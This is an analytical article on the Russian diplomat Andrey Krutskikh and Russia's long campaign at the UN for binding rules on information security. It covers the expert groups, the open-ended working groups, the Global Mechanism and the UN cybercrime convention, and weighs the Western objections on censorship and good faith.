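# Andrey Krutskikh and Russia's diplomatic stance on military AI and information security

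## Krutskikh's career and the UN groups he worked in

Andrey Vladimirovich Krutskikh is a Russian diplomat who for most of two decades was Moscow's chief negotiator in international talks on the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for the field). Throughout that time, Russia sought binding international rules on how states may use computer networks against one another. Krutskikh chaired the earliest UN expert groups on the subject, became President Vladimir Putin's special representative for it in 2014, and from 2020 also ran the Foreign Ministry department in charge of it. His old department now also speaks about artificial intelligence, although states discuss lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action) in another forum, the CCW expert group in Geneva.

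### Offices and successors

Krutskikh, born in 1951, graduated in 1973 from MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university in Moscow, and joined the ministry the same year. His official biography, published by Russia's National Association for International Information Security (NAIIS) when he was appointed department director, lists postings at the embassies in Washington and Ottawa and at the consulate general in Montreal. In Moscow he worked in the departments for North America, for security and disarmament, and for "new challenges and threats". He thus worked on disarmament and relations with the United States before turning to computer networks, and some of the proposals he later defended reflect that background. One of them, a Russian–American agreement on preventing incidents in the information space, was modeled on a 1972 agreement between the two countries' navies.

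Krutskikh represented the president as special representative and, as director from 13 January 2020, led the foreign ministry's staff working on information security. He held both offices in December 2021, when he told a congress of political scientists that a war in cyberspace was already under way and "unfolding very intensively". TASS reported the remark in *Full-blown warfare in cyberspace in progress, says Russian diplomat*.

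From 2017 Krutskikh also directed MGIMO's centre for international information security, and he edited a three-volume textbook on the subject, published in 2019 and enlarged in 2021. In *International Information Security*, an interview with a Moscow journal of international relations, Krutskikh (2022) said openly that the centre "defends the national interests of the Russian Federation" and gives Russian foreign policy expert support. He described NAIIS in similar terms. Its charter commits it to promoting Russian initiatives and to studying open problems so that state bodies can form their negotiating positions, and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council heads its supervisory board. Diplomats, scholars and security officials worked so closely together that it is hard to say which ideas were Krutskikh's own. His statements in office are best read as the government's position in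 his words, and his influence as the result of working on one issue for a very long time.

Krutskikh still headed the department in the spring of 2022, but by November Artur Lyukmanov was its acting head. Krutskikh still held the presidential title on 14 October 2022, when, according to TASS's *Russian-US dialogue on cybersecurity practically ceased to exist*, he blamed Washington for the collapse of the bilateral talks. Putin gave the title to Lyukmanov by a decree of 25 July 2023, when Krutskikh was in his early seventies. Interfax's *Russian Foreign Ministry's Int'l Info Security Dept head Lyukmanov appointed presidential envoy* mentions Krutskikh only as the previous holder, with no reason for the change and no new post for him. It is unclear what he has done since.

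Like Krutskikh, Lyukmanov held both offices at once; NAIIS's *Agenda XVII Forum* (2023) lists him with both in September 2023. He kept the presidential post for three years. In August 2026 Putin appointed him ambassador to Egypt and representative to the Arab League, according to Feshchuk's *Путин назначил нового посла России в Египте* (2026), on the state broadcaster's news site. Putin then released him as special representative by a decree of 17 September. RIA Novosti's *Путин освободил Люкманова с поста спецпредставителя по информбезопасности* (2026) names no successor, and Putin does not appear to have chosen one by early December 2026.

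The department's acting director is Andrei Akulchev. He was a principal counsellor there in September 2024, when he moderated a session listed in NAIIS's *Agenda of the XVIII International Forum* (2024), and the MGIMO AI Centre lists him as a deputy director a year later. At the Russia–Africa forum in Moscow on 29 October 2026, Akulchev said that Russia's initiatives aimed, among other things, at universal, legally binding norms, according to RIA Novosti's *В МИД России назвали голос Африки в вопросах кибербезопасности важным* (2026). Krutskikh had asked for such norms in 2022. The demand has outlasted two special representatives, which suggests that it is the Russian state's position more than any one negotiator's.

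### Information security and cybersecurity

All of these officials hold, or held, titles containing the words "information security", and that term reflects much of the Russian position. "Cybersecurity", which Krutskikh called the more usual term in Western scholarship, means protecting networks, devices and data against intrusions, the theft of files and the disabling of systems. In Russian usage, "information security" includes all of that and also the protection of the state and society against harmful content and influence from abroad.

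A Russian official would consider a foreign disinformation campaign an attack on information security because it targets the country's political life. For example, a foreign government might open several thousand false accounts on a social network a month before an election and use them to spread an invented story about how officials will count the votes. A specialist in cybersecurity, in the narrow sense, would have nothing to repair, since nobody stole a password and the network worked as designed.

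The ministry's recent statements on AI follow the wider meaning of information security. Aleshin (2026) reported in *МИД РФ* that in November 2026 Ernest Chernukhin, a deputy director of the department, called for international law to regulate deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound made with AI) of the Russian foreign minister, and complained that no such regulation existed yet. Chernukhin was concerned about what people might believe and do after seeing a deepfake, which does not involve hacking a computer. Akulchev used the same wide meaning at the Africa forum. In one speech, he covered both fraudsters and illegal call centres using AI and states using ICTs to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and undermine their territorial integrity.

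Translation and journalism often blur the distinction between cybersecurity and information security. In 2021, an English-language TASS report called Krutskikh a representative for "cooperation in cybersecurity", though his Russian title refers to information security. RIA Novosti, also a Russian agency, used "cybersecurity" in its headline on Akulchev's speech, though the sentence it quoted from him had "international information security". Readers who see only the Western term may think a Russian proposal is a plan against hacking and miss the part about content. Western governments have objected to that part since the talks began, because a government could also use a rule against harmful foreign influence to keep out foreign news.

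The wider meaning also bears on who should run the internet. On this view, information from abroad can injure a state, so the state needs a say over the channels that carry it. Krutskikh argued in the 2022 interview that states should have a larger role in governing the internet, keep a sovereign right to regulate their national segments, and hand the central functions to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which governments hold the votes. At present a private non-profit body, ICANN, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses. Krutskikh called its non-state status a "screen" for American hegemony and maintained that the US government controls the allocation of names and numbers. That overstates US control, at least for 2022, because Washington gave up its contractual oversight of those functions in 2016, though ICANN is still a Californian corporation under American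 law.

### The 1998 resolution and the expert groups

Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution on developments in information and telecommunications "in the context of international security". It submitted the draft to the First Committee, the General Assembly committee that deals with disarmament and international security, and so treated computer networks as a matter between states, like missiles and chemical weapons. A different committee handles crime, and the UN's later treaty on cybercrime took that route. The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote as resolution 53/70. The resolution only asked governments to send the Secretary-General their views on information security, the definition of its basic terms and whether it needed international principles.

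Russia next wanted a study by experts, in what the UN calls a Group of Governmental Experts. Krutskikh dates that initiative to 2001, and the experts first met in 2004. The General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to set up such a group, and between 15 and 25 states each send an expert. The group holds a few closed sessions and then tries to agree on a report. Krutskikh describes the experts as taking part in a personal capacity, but in practice they are mostly diplomats and officials under instruction. They work by consensus, so a single expert can block a report, and their recommendations do not bind any state.

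Krutskikh chaired the group of 2004–2005, which had 15 members and ended without a report. The UN's disarmament office later described two disputes. The experts agreed that ICTs mattered for national security but could not settle how to describe the threat from states that exploit them for military purposes. They also disagreed about whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it, and in particular about the claim that states should control content crossing their borders as a matter of national security. This second dispute, over the wording of a draft, was the one between information security and cybersecurity. Anatoly Streltsov, a member of the Russian delegation and later vice-president of NAIIS, said the main obstacle was whether existing international law sufficiently covered the hostile use of ICTs for political and military ends. The two explanations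 are reasonably compatible, because a government that thinks existing law has gaps will want a new treaty and then has to say what the treaty should cover.

In the 2022 interview, Krutskikh praised the efficiency of the expert groups and cited their consensus reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015. He did not mention the earlier group of 15 experts that failed to reach consensus under his chairmanship. He also chaired the 2009–2010 group, which again had 15 experts and did reach consensus.

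The 2010 report is short and cautious. The experts noted increased reporting that states were developing ICTs as tools of warfare and intelligence, which came close to the wording their predecessors had been unable to agree on. They recommended further dialogue on norms for state use of ICTs, measures to build confidence and reduce risk (including exchanges of views on the use of ICTs in conflict), sharing information on national laws and strategies, help for less developed countries, and work on common terms and definitions. Twelve years after the first resolution, governments still had no agreed vocabulary, and the group reached consensus partly by postponing the argument about content.

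An Australian diplomat, Deborah Stokes, chaired the next group, and its 2013 report went a good deal further. The experts agreed that international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of ICTs, that state sovereignty extends to ICT infrastructure on a state's territory, and that efforts to secure ICTs must go together with respect for human rights. Western governments gained a statement that existing law already covered the field, which weakened the case for a new treaty, while Russia gained the language on sovereignty.

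The experts had not settled how the law of armed conflict, the rules on what soldiers may attack and how, would apply in practice to operations over networks. A group of mostly Western lawyers, invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, published a detailed answer the same year, the *Tallinn Manual*. Krutskikh conceded that the manual was an academic work without legal force, but saw it as an attempt to promote the Western negotiating position by "essentially legitimizing the use of ICTs for military purposes". The objection has some logic, since rules for fighting with a weapon presuppose that armies may use it. The usual reply is that the laws of war limit the use of every weapon without justifying any war, and that armies will use networks whether or not lawyers write rules for it.

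The group of 2014–2015, with 20 experts and a Brazilian chairman, Carlos Luís Dantas Coutinho Perez, produced the text that diplomats still quote most. It contains 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in peacetime. Under one of them, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with ICTs. Under another, a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a hospital network, or impairs its service to the public. Under a third, a state should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency team for computer incidents, or use its own team for malicious activity abroad.

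The wording of these norms leaves a government room to deny a violation. It can say that it did not know what a hacking group on its territory was doing, or that an operation against a power station broke no rule of international law, perhaps because an armed conflict was already in progress, in which case the norm on infrastructure would not apply. All three norms concern systems, so a campaign of false stories on social media would violate none of them. The 2015 report comes closest to the Russian concern in its chapter on international law, which lists non-intervention in the internal affairs of other states among the principles that apply. Krutskikh included the same principle in his own list in 2022. Every government accepts this old principle, but governments disagree about when a message from abroad amounts to intervention.

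At the end of 2015, the General Assembly called by consensus on all states to be guided by the report. In 2018 Russia put its own version of the norms into resolution 73/27, which the Assembly passed by a divided vote. The resolution also created the OEWG, a working group open to every UN member. Krutskikh counted the norms as a Russian achievement but did not think they were sufficient. He said in 2022 that norms that are "voluntary and recommendatory in nature" could not maintain strategic stability, and that the "rules of the road" for ICTs needed the force of law.

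## His case for a binding treaty on information security

Krutskikh explained why he wanted binding rules in two interviews in the first half of 2022, one with the Moscow journal and the other with Newsweek. The Newsweek interview appeared in late March, about a month after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He argued that attacks through ICTs could set off a war between major powers, that binding law could restrain states in a way voluntary norms do not, and that all states must have an equal part in writing that law.

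### The argument

Krutskikh feared that cyberattacks could lead to war because essential services depend on ICTs and victims may blame the wrong party when attackers hide who they are. He warned that an abrupt cut in communications at hospitals, water systems or power companies could cost lives. He told Newsweek that an attack, even one that was accidental or staged to look like another country's work, "can easily trigger escalation between states". For example, if malware shut down a power grid during a border crisis and a third party had planted traces leading to the neighbouring state, the government might have only hours to decide whether the blackout was the start of a military attack. Krutskikh therefore counted information security among the factors that directly influence strategic stability, a term from nuclear diplomacy for a balance in which neither side gains by striking first.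 He had once served on a delegation that negotiated with Washington over strategic offensive arms.

A cyberattack could start a war, as Krutskikh feared, but none is known to have done so. Governments have responded to even very costly attacks with sanctions, indictments and operations of their own.

Krutskikh used road traffic to illustrate the weakness of voluntary norms. Without mandatory traffic rules there would be chaos, he said, and without legal regulation of ICTs "we are walking through a minefield". Among Western observers, Meyer (2026) similarly judged in *Global Cyber Security*, written for the organisation ICT4Peace, that new technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced efforts to set norms. Krutskikh also said that Western countries had raised their attacks on Russia to as many as a million a week. Tolstukhina (2023), of the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow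 think tank, cited a figure from the security service FSB of a little over 5,000 hacker attacks on critical infrastructure since the start of 2022. The two figures count different things, and neither shows whether a treaty would have prevented any of the attacks.

The step from there to a treaty is the weakest part of the argument. Traffic rules work because the police can identify a driver and a court can fine him, and no authority has comparable power over states. A treaty would also have to add something to existing law. The UN Charter already binds states to refrain from force, and in the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025) they reaffirmed that the voluntary norms do not replace or alter such obligations.

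A binding treaty could add agreed definitions, a duty to change national law, and a clearer basis for accusing a violator, but the accuser would have to know who the violator is. According to Tolstukhina, Russia holds that nobody can accurately identify the source of a computer attack, and wrote this view into its convention concept. If that is right, a state could break a treaty as safely as it now ignores a norm. Krutskikh proposed a partial answer, to "deanonymize the Internet", which he said the United States had refused. That would take away much of ordinary users' privacy, and a capable intelligence service would probably still work through other people's machines. Legal force also does not guarantee that an agreement lasts. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a binding nuclear treaty with the United States, in February 2023.

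Krutskikh told Newsweek that states should promise never to turn information and communication technologies (ICTs) into weapons, or use them to punish one another or meddle in other countries' internal affairs. They would also promise never to use ICTs to disrupt critical infrastructure, incite violence and hatred, or help terrorists, extremists and other criminals. The infrastructure promise is stricter than the voluntary 2015 norm, which covers only acts that already breach international law. Taken literally, it would forbid an army at war to switch off a military power supply through a network, even if the law of war allowed the army to bomb the same installation.

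Not all of Russia's proposals were to be legally binding. Krutskikh recalled that in September 2020 Putin had offered Washington regular talks, emergency channels running partly through the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centres, and mutual guarantees against interference in elections. Putin had also proposed a worldwide agreement not to strike first with ICTs, which was to be a "political commitment". Krutskikh complained that there had been no substantive response.

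His demand for equality concerns who writes the rules. Most governments have no seat in an expert group and learn the outcome from its report. In the OEWG, every UN member can take part "on an equal footing", and Krutskikh noted with approval that people called it the "Cyber General Assembly". He defended his plan to hand internet governance to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) on similar grounds. He said the ITU had the "necessary expertise and legitimacy" but that the United States and its partners "openly sabotaged" its participation. Governments make the decisions in the ITU but mainly advise in ICANN, the present coordinator. The change would give small states more say relative to Washington, and governments more say relative to the companies, engineers and users who take part in ICANN.

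Krutskikh did not apply the principle of equality consistently. He told both interviewers that Russia and the United States bore a special responsibility for peace and security, which is the language of two great powers settling matters between themselves. His complaint about access to the meetings was fairer. Tolstukhina quotes him as objecting that authorised Russian negotiators faced restrictions on entering UN headquarters in New York, which they need American visas to reach.

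### The Code of Conduct and the draft conventions

Russia's first detailed proposal at the UN was voluntary. On 12 September 2011, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the Secretary-General an International Code of Conduct for Information Security, open to any state. The four sent a revised version in January 2015, together with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All six belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body led by China and Russia.

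| Subject | Code of 2011 | Code of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | No hostile acts or aggression through ICTs, and no spread of "information weapons" | No use of ICTs against international peace and security; "information weapons" disappear |
| Interference and content | Cooperation in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment" | A separate promise not to use ICTs to interfere in other states' internal affairs; cooperation in curbing incitement to terrorism, separatism, extremism and hatred |
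| Individual rights | Freedom to seek and spread information, on condition of obeying national law | The same rights online as offline, within the limits that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows |
| Internet governance | A "multilateral, transparent and democratic" system | The same role and equal responsibility for all states |

The sponsors were evidently trying to answer some of their critics. They dropped the clause on culture and made a human rights treaty, rather than national law, the standard for permissible limits on speech. But they kept the duty to curb certain content, which Western governments objected to most, and put more emphasis on non-intervention. The General Assembly never voted on either version.

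Russia meant the information security convention to be binding from the outset. It presented the first draft on 21–22 September 2011 in Yekaterinburg, at an international meeting of senior security officials. The draft was structured like a treaty, with 23 articles, definitions of terms such as "information war" and "information weapon", and separate chapters on military conflict, terrorism and crime. It would have required parties to refrain from plans and doctrines that could provoke threats in the information space. Each party would have kept the right to manage its own information space under its own laws.

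Krutskikh told the journal that 52 states "acted as co-authors" of this draft, citing an article in the newspaper Kommersant. That figure appears to be the number of countries that attended a presentation of the draft, since press coverage at the time described a closed meeting of security officials from 52 countries. Russia published the text as its own concept. The Code, sent to the UN only ten days earlier, had four sponsors, and it would be strange if 48 more governments had backed a more demanding document so quickly without leaving any record of it.

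Krutskikh said that Russia submitted an updated draft in 2021, when the second OEWG was beginning its work, but he did not say what had changed. Russia circulated a further version as an official General Assembly document in May 2023, two months before Putin replaced him as special representative. Its few co-sponsors included Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. The 2011 draft had articles ready for signature, but the 2023 text is an outline of the aims, principles and subjects that a future UN convention should cover, perhaps because hesitant governments would find an outline easier to accept. Crime had by then moved to separate negotiations on a cybercrime treaty. The proposal was still based on sovereign equality, non-interference, and a state's authority over its own part of the information space.

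### The breakdown of 2017 and the law of war

The expert groups stopped agreeing between the Code and the last of these drafts. The 2016–2017 group, which had 25 members and was chaired by Karsten Geier of Germany, was supposed to build on the 2015 report and explain how international law applies to ICTs. It ended in June 2017 without a consensus report because the experts could not agree on a passage about self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict.

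Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence after an "armed attack". A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which are milder steps that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the offender stop. If a foreign agency were wiping the records of a country's tax office, for example, that country might disable the agency's servers. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies once fighting has begun.

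The Cuban expert, Miguel Rodríguez, publicly objected that the draft treated malicious use of ICTs as equivalent to an armed attack, and so gave states a pretext for military retaliation. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without limits. Russia and China also opposed the passage. Krutskikh's worry about false flags partly supports their position, because a right to hit back is dangerous when the victim may misidentify the attacker. Such a right also favours countries with strong intelligence services, since they can claim to know who was responsible. But existing law already requires a victim to aim its response at the state responsible, and a government under attack is unlikely to wait for the UN to settle the question.

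Tolstukhina writes that Russia wants a special branch of international law for the information space because current rules may not always fit it, while the United States and its allies consider existing law sufficient. She adds that Russia regards military and political use of ICTs as unacceptable, whereas the United States accepts that armies may use them. Krutskikh's complaint about the *Tallinn Manual* rests on the Russian position.

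Cuba made the same case in July 2025. In the UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), its delegation warned against "tacitly consenting to the possibility of armed conflict in cyberspace" and called for ICTs to be used only for peaceful purposes. Western states reply that the law of war limits fighting that happens anyway. If humanitarian law did not apply to ICTs, for example, it would protect a hospital's building from missiles but not its patient records and ventilators from hackers. A ban on military use might protect them better while every army obeyed it, but they would have no protection after the first violation.

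The Western side has the stronger argument here, partly because Russia has conceded much of it. Under Russia's 2011 draft convention, humanitarian law would have limited the parties' choice of means in "information warfare". In 2021 a Russian expert joined the consensus of the sixth expert group, whose members noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". Krutskikh made his complaint about legitimising military use a year later. By 2025 all UN members had also acknowledged in the OEWG's final report that a number of states were developing military ICT capabilities and that ICTs had already been used in conflicts.

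### Russia's victory of 2018 and the two OEWGs

After the failure of 2017, Russia took the subject to the whole UN membership. On 5 December 2018 the General Assembly adopted Russia's resolution 73/27, which set up the OEWG, by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. The United States had proposed a rival text that created another expert group, and on 22 December the Assembly adopted that too, as resolution 73/266, by 138 votes to 12, with 16 abstentions. The American resolution won more support, but Russia got the forum it wanted, where it could look for allies among states that had never had a seat in an expert group.

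The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 must have voted for both resolutions. These governments evidently cared more about having talks than about choosing between Moscow and Washington, and voting for the OEWG did not mean they supported a treaty. The two bodies then worked side by side until 2021. UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT 7 Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026) describes how this arrangement strained the resources of smaller states in particular and contributed to calls for a single process.

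Both groups reached consensus in 2021. In the OEWG's report, all UN members reaffirmed that international law applies to ICTs and that states could develop further norms over time. They listed "the possibility of additional legally binding obligations" among the proposals that lacked full agreement, and passed it on to the next OEWG, which the General Assembly had already created at the end of 2020 through another Russian resolution. Krutskikh said an "impressive majority" had supported the resolution, though about 50 states voted against it. He called the OEWG the key platform for discussing the future convention, and the 2021 report gave him grounds to say that the idea was still on the UN's agenda.

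Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired the second group, which met until July 2025. It produced a directory of national contact points for computer incidents. Vorontsov (2025) claimed the directory as a Russian initiative in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. The group's members also agreed by consensus to replace temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

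The second group achieved much less on law. Its final report mentions humanitarian law as a subject on which states expressed views, and records that they discussed possible gaps in existing law and further binding obligations. Digital Watch, which follows the UN talks, noted complaints that the report had dropped references to humanitarian law but kept minority proposals for new conventions. Complaints also came from outside the West. Brazil regretted that the report failed to capture the discussions on humanitarian law, and Egypt called the absence of a dedicated group on international law in the new body "very alarming". Australia was also disappointed, but all three states joined the consensus. Russia thus kept its proposal under discussion but did not persuade the other members to negotiate on it.

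### What the Global Mechanism may do

The mandate that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2024 allows the Global Mechanism to discuss a treaty. The Mechanism can study whether existing law leaves gaps and "further consider the development of additional legally-binding obligations". But the mandate includes no instruction to draft a convention, and the Mechanism takes all decisions by consensus, so the United States or any other member can stop a negotiation from starting.

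Russia itself wanted the consensus rule. Vorontsov, a deputy director of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told the First Committee in October 2025 that consensus on both political and procedural matters would ensure the equal participation of every state. He also said that Russia was ready for a substantive discussion of legally binding agreements. The rule prevents a Western majority from outvoting Russia, but it also allows opponents of Russia's treaty to block it.

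The new body's first year followed this pattern. At the organisational session in March 2026, Russia disputed how the UN's disarmament office had handled the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, and insisted that all decisions needed consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. With Iran, it also asked for an agenda that matched the mandate exactly, as Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records. The exact wording matters to Russia because it includes the phrase on binding obligations.

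At the first plenary session, on 20–24 July 2026, the Russian delegation particularly emphasized binding agreements and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices for developing countries. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) describes moving towards additional binding obligations as the Mechanism's most important function and says they should take account of the convention concept. The association had made that case at an online meeting three days before the session.

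The Mechanism has no obvious place for such work. The plenary meets for a week a year and has to cover threats, norms, law, confidence-building and help for poorer countries. In July 2026 it gave international law part of one day. More detailed work belongs to two thematic groups, which hold their first meetings on 7–11 December 2026. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), one will deal with emerging threats to critical infrastructure and the other with the basic capacities states need to protect it. The members could add a temporary group on law, but only by consensus. Egypt has asked for a round table on the subject, which would be easier to arrange.

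EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) concludes that the dispute between supporters of new obligations and defenders of the existing framework has moved into a permanent venue. It recommends judging the first five-year cycle by practical results, such as a contact directory that works in a crisis, rather than by progress towards a treaty. This assessment will probably hold until the first review conference, due in 2030. Russia's one other route is through the General Assembly, which can open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did on cybercrime in 2019. Any resulting convention would bind only the states that ratified it, so the United States, whose conduct Krutskikh most wanted to restrain, could stay out.

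## Western objections and the evidence on them

Western critics distrusted Krutskikh's proposals mainly because they expected governments to use a treaty on information security to justify censorship, and because they suspected Russia of seeking limits on others while its own agencies kept breaking into foreign networks. The UN Convention against Cybercrime provides some evidence on censorship, since Russia also proposed that treaty and other governments had to accept or reject what it wanted in the text. The evidence on Russia's good faith includes a much-quoted speech by Krutskikh, a decade of interrupted talks with Washington and a long list of attacks that Western governments attribute to Russian agencies.

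### The censorship objection

Critics of the Code of Conduct object mainly to its commitment to cooperate in curbing certain information, which in the 2011 version included information that undermines another country's stability. A report on a minister's bribes might qualify if it set off protests, and the minister's government could then ask the other signatories to help suppress it. The 2015 version dropped the reference to stability but kept "extremism", a word with no agreed definition in international law. Russian courts have banned the Jehovah's Witnesses and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation as extremist.

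The six sponsors of the 2015 Code had signed a more explicit information security agreement within the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2009. Alexander Seger, writing in Just Security in October 2025, quotes its description of harmful information, which includes anything that "distorts the perception of the political system". Under that definition, a government could treat ordinary criticism from abroad as a security threat.

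Russia's domestic policy also supports the objection about censorship. The Information Security Doctrine that Putin approved in December 2016, quoted in *No Water's Edge* (Wilde and Sherman, 2023), lists human rights organisations among the groups involved when foreign intelligence services try to destabilise a country. Wilde and Sherman argue that Russian leaders sincerely fear such influence and have long regarded opposition at home as the work of enemies abroad. If so, the censorship problem is worse, because officials who believe that a protest is a foreign operation will apply a ban on foreign influence to the protesters.

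Russian officials reply that Western governments also restrict speech. Russia's concept note for the cybercrime talks, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies*, pointed out that the states opposed to international rules on extremism had very detailed provisions on it in their own laws. Russian delegate Bukin told TASS that such states were "hiding behind human rights slogans" to preserve their domination of the information space.

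This argument has some merit. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and Britain punishes the encouragement of terrorism. In March 2022 the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, partly on grounds of public order and security similar to those Russia cites. But RT was able to challenge the ban in an independent court, though it lost. An international rule on extremism would go further than any of these measures because it would require governments to help enforce one another's restrictions, including those of states without independent courts.

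### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention has been the main treaty on computer crime since 2001. Russia helped to prepare it but was the only Council member never to sign it, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, an August 2026 explainer by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Krutskikh's best-documented involvement is a 2014 article he wrote with Anatoly Streltsov. They argued that the Convention violates sovereignty by permitting investigations across borders, according to a summary in *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals* by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists.

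Article 32 of the treaty, to which they objected, does let police in one member country obtain data stored in another without asking its government, if the data are public or someone with lawful authority to disclose them consents. Seger, who was executive secretary of the Council's committee on the convention, replies that the G8's justice and interior ministers had agreed to the same provision in Moscow in 1999. He thinks Russia stayed out because it had little interest in effective cooperation and because most members rejected its ideas about controlling information. He is defending his former institution, but the consent requirement makes the threat to sovereignty smaller than the two Russians suggested.

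Russia lobbied unsuccessfully for a UN cybercrime treaty at a crime congress in Brazil in 2010 and circulated a draft in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly adopted Russia's resolution 74/247, which set up a committee to write the treaty, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2021) noted that 93 states had opposed the resolution or abstained, and warned that many governments behind it used cybercrime as a pretext to crack down on rights. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that other opponents questioned the need for a new treaty when the Budapest Convention already existed.

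Russia's draft of July 2021 supported the rights groups' suspicions. According to Lokmat Times (2021), the draft would have raised the number of internationally recognised cybercrimes from nine to 23, including extremism and the "rehabilitation of Nazism". Deputy Prosecutor General Petr Gorodov presented it in Vienna. Krutskikh's department dealt with information security as a whole, but nothing shows that he wrote these clauses.

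Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations told OCCRP that Russia's proposals on content were "almost word for word the same" as its March 2022 law on false information, which allows up to 15 years in prison for false statements about the army. Some of this language was still in the committee's draft of January 2023, which, according to *Cleaning up the internet* (2023), covered both false information that could cause social unrest and calls for "subversive or armed activities". That same month, *The U.N. Cybercrime Convention Should Not Become a Tool for Political Control* (Bannelier, 2023) noted that states still disagreed on how to define cybercrime and which human rights safeguards to include.

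Russia lost most of these arguments. Its invasion of Ukraine, which began as the committee was starting work, hardened opinion against Russia. An official close to the talks told OCCRP that several countries rejected the clause on Nazism because they expected Russia to use it against Ukraine. The General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024 without the offences of extremism and subversion. Its core provisions on crimes, investigative powers and cooperation come from the Budapest Convention, as even a paper on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh largely accepts. Iran, with Russian support, tried and failed to have the human rights safeguards voted out. Russia did get the words "information and communications technology systems" into the title, and a promise of negotiations on a supplementary protocol that could add further crimes.

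The result of the UN talks also failed to displace the older Budapest Convention. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) notes that Brazil and Nigeria joined the Budapest Convention while the talks were under way. By Meduza's count, the convention had 82 members by August 2026.

Rights groups still have one good objection. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, points out that states must also help one another gather electronic evidence of serious offences that have nothing to do with hacking. The convention counts a crime as serious if the maximum penalty is at least four years in prison, and each state sets its own penalties. Russia could therefore ask another member to identify an anonymous blogger whom it accuses of lying about the army. The other government is allowed to refuse if it believes that Russia is prosecuting the blogger for political opinions, as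 Germany probably would, but Belarus would probably agree to help.

The harshest American criticism goes too far. FDD's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that Russia could use the convention to force the United States to accept or even assist repression. That is unlikely because governments have the right to refuse cooperation, and the United States has not signed. The critics were right about what Russia wanted but underestimated how much of it other governments could remove from the text.

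Seventy-one states and the European Union signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the United Nations. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, counted Estonia as the 78th state in June 2026. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that 96 countries had signed by early December but only three had ratified, and that the convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam in its entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Russia, which initiated the convention, signed on the first day but has not yet ratified it. According to Meduza, Russia planned to put the treaty before parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations.

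Deputy Foreign Minister Dmitry Lyubinsky described the UN cybercrime convention in May 2026 as "the first universal legally binding treaty in international information security", according to TASS's *Russia urges UN member states to join cybercrime convention*. This overstates the treaty's scope. It obliges states to prosecute criminals and share evidence, but does not limit what armies and intelligence services may do to foreign networks, which was Krutskikh's main subject.

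The argument over content will resume in Vienna in January 2027, when talks on the protocol are due to begin, according to RAPSI. Propp sees the meeting as another chance for Russia to pursue its effort to control information. Outside groups may have little say in how states apply the convention itself. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on how such groups may take part in meetings of the treaty's members.

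### The 1948 remarks

Krutskikh made the remarks his critics quote most often in February 2016, at Infoforum, an information security conference in Moscow. He told his listeners that they might think they were living in 2016, but "we are living in 1948". The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. He said the Americans had not taken Soviet proposals to ban nuclear weapons seriously before the test, but afterwards "they started talking to us on an equal footing". He then warned that Russia was on the verge of having "something" in the information arena that would again let it talk to the Americans as equals.

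The remarks became well known in the West eleven months later through a Washington Post column, *Russia's radical new strategy for information warfare* (Ignatius, 2017). Later works, such as the American book *Weaponizing Cyberspace*, give the passage in English. Nobody appears to have published a Russian transcript, so his tone and the exact sense of "something" are hard to judge.

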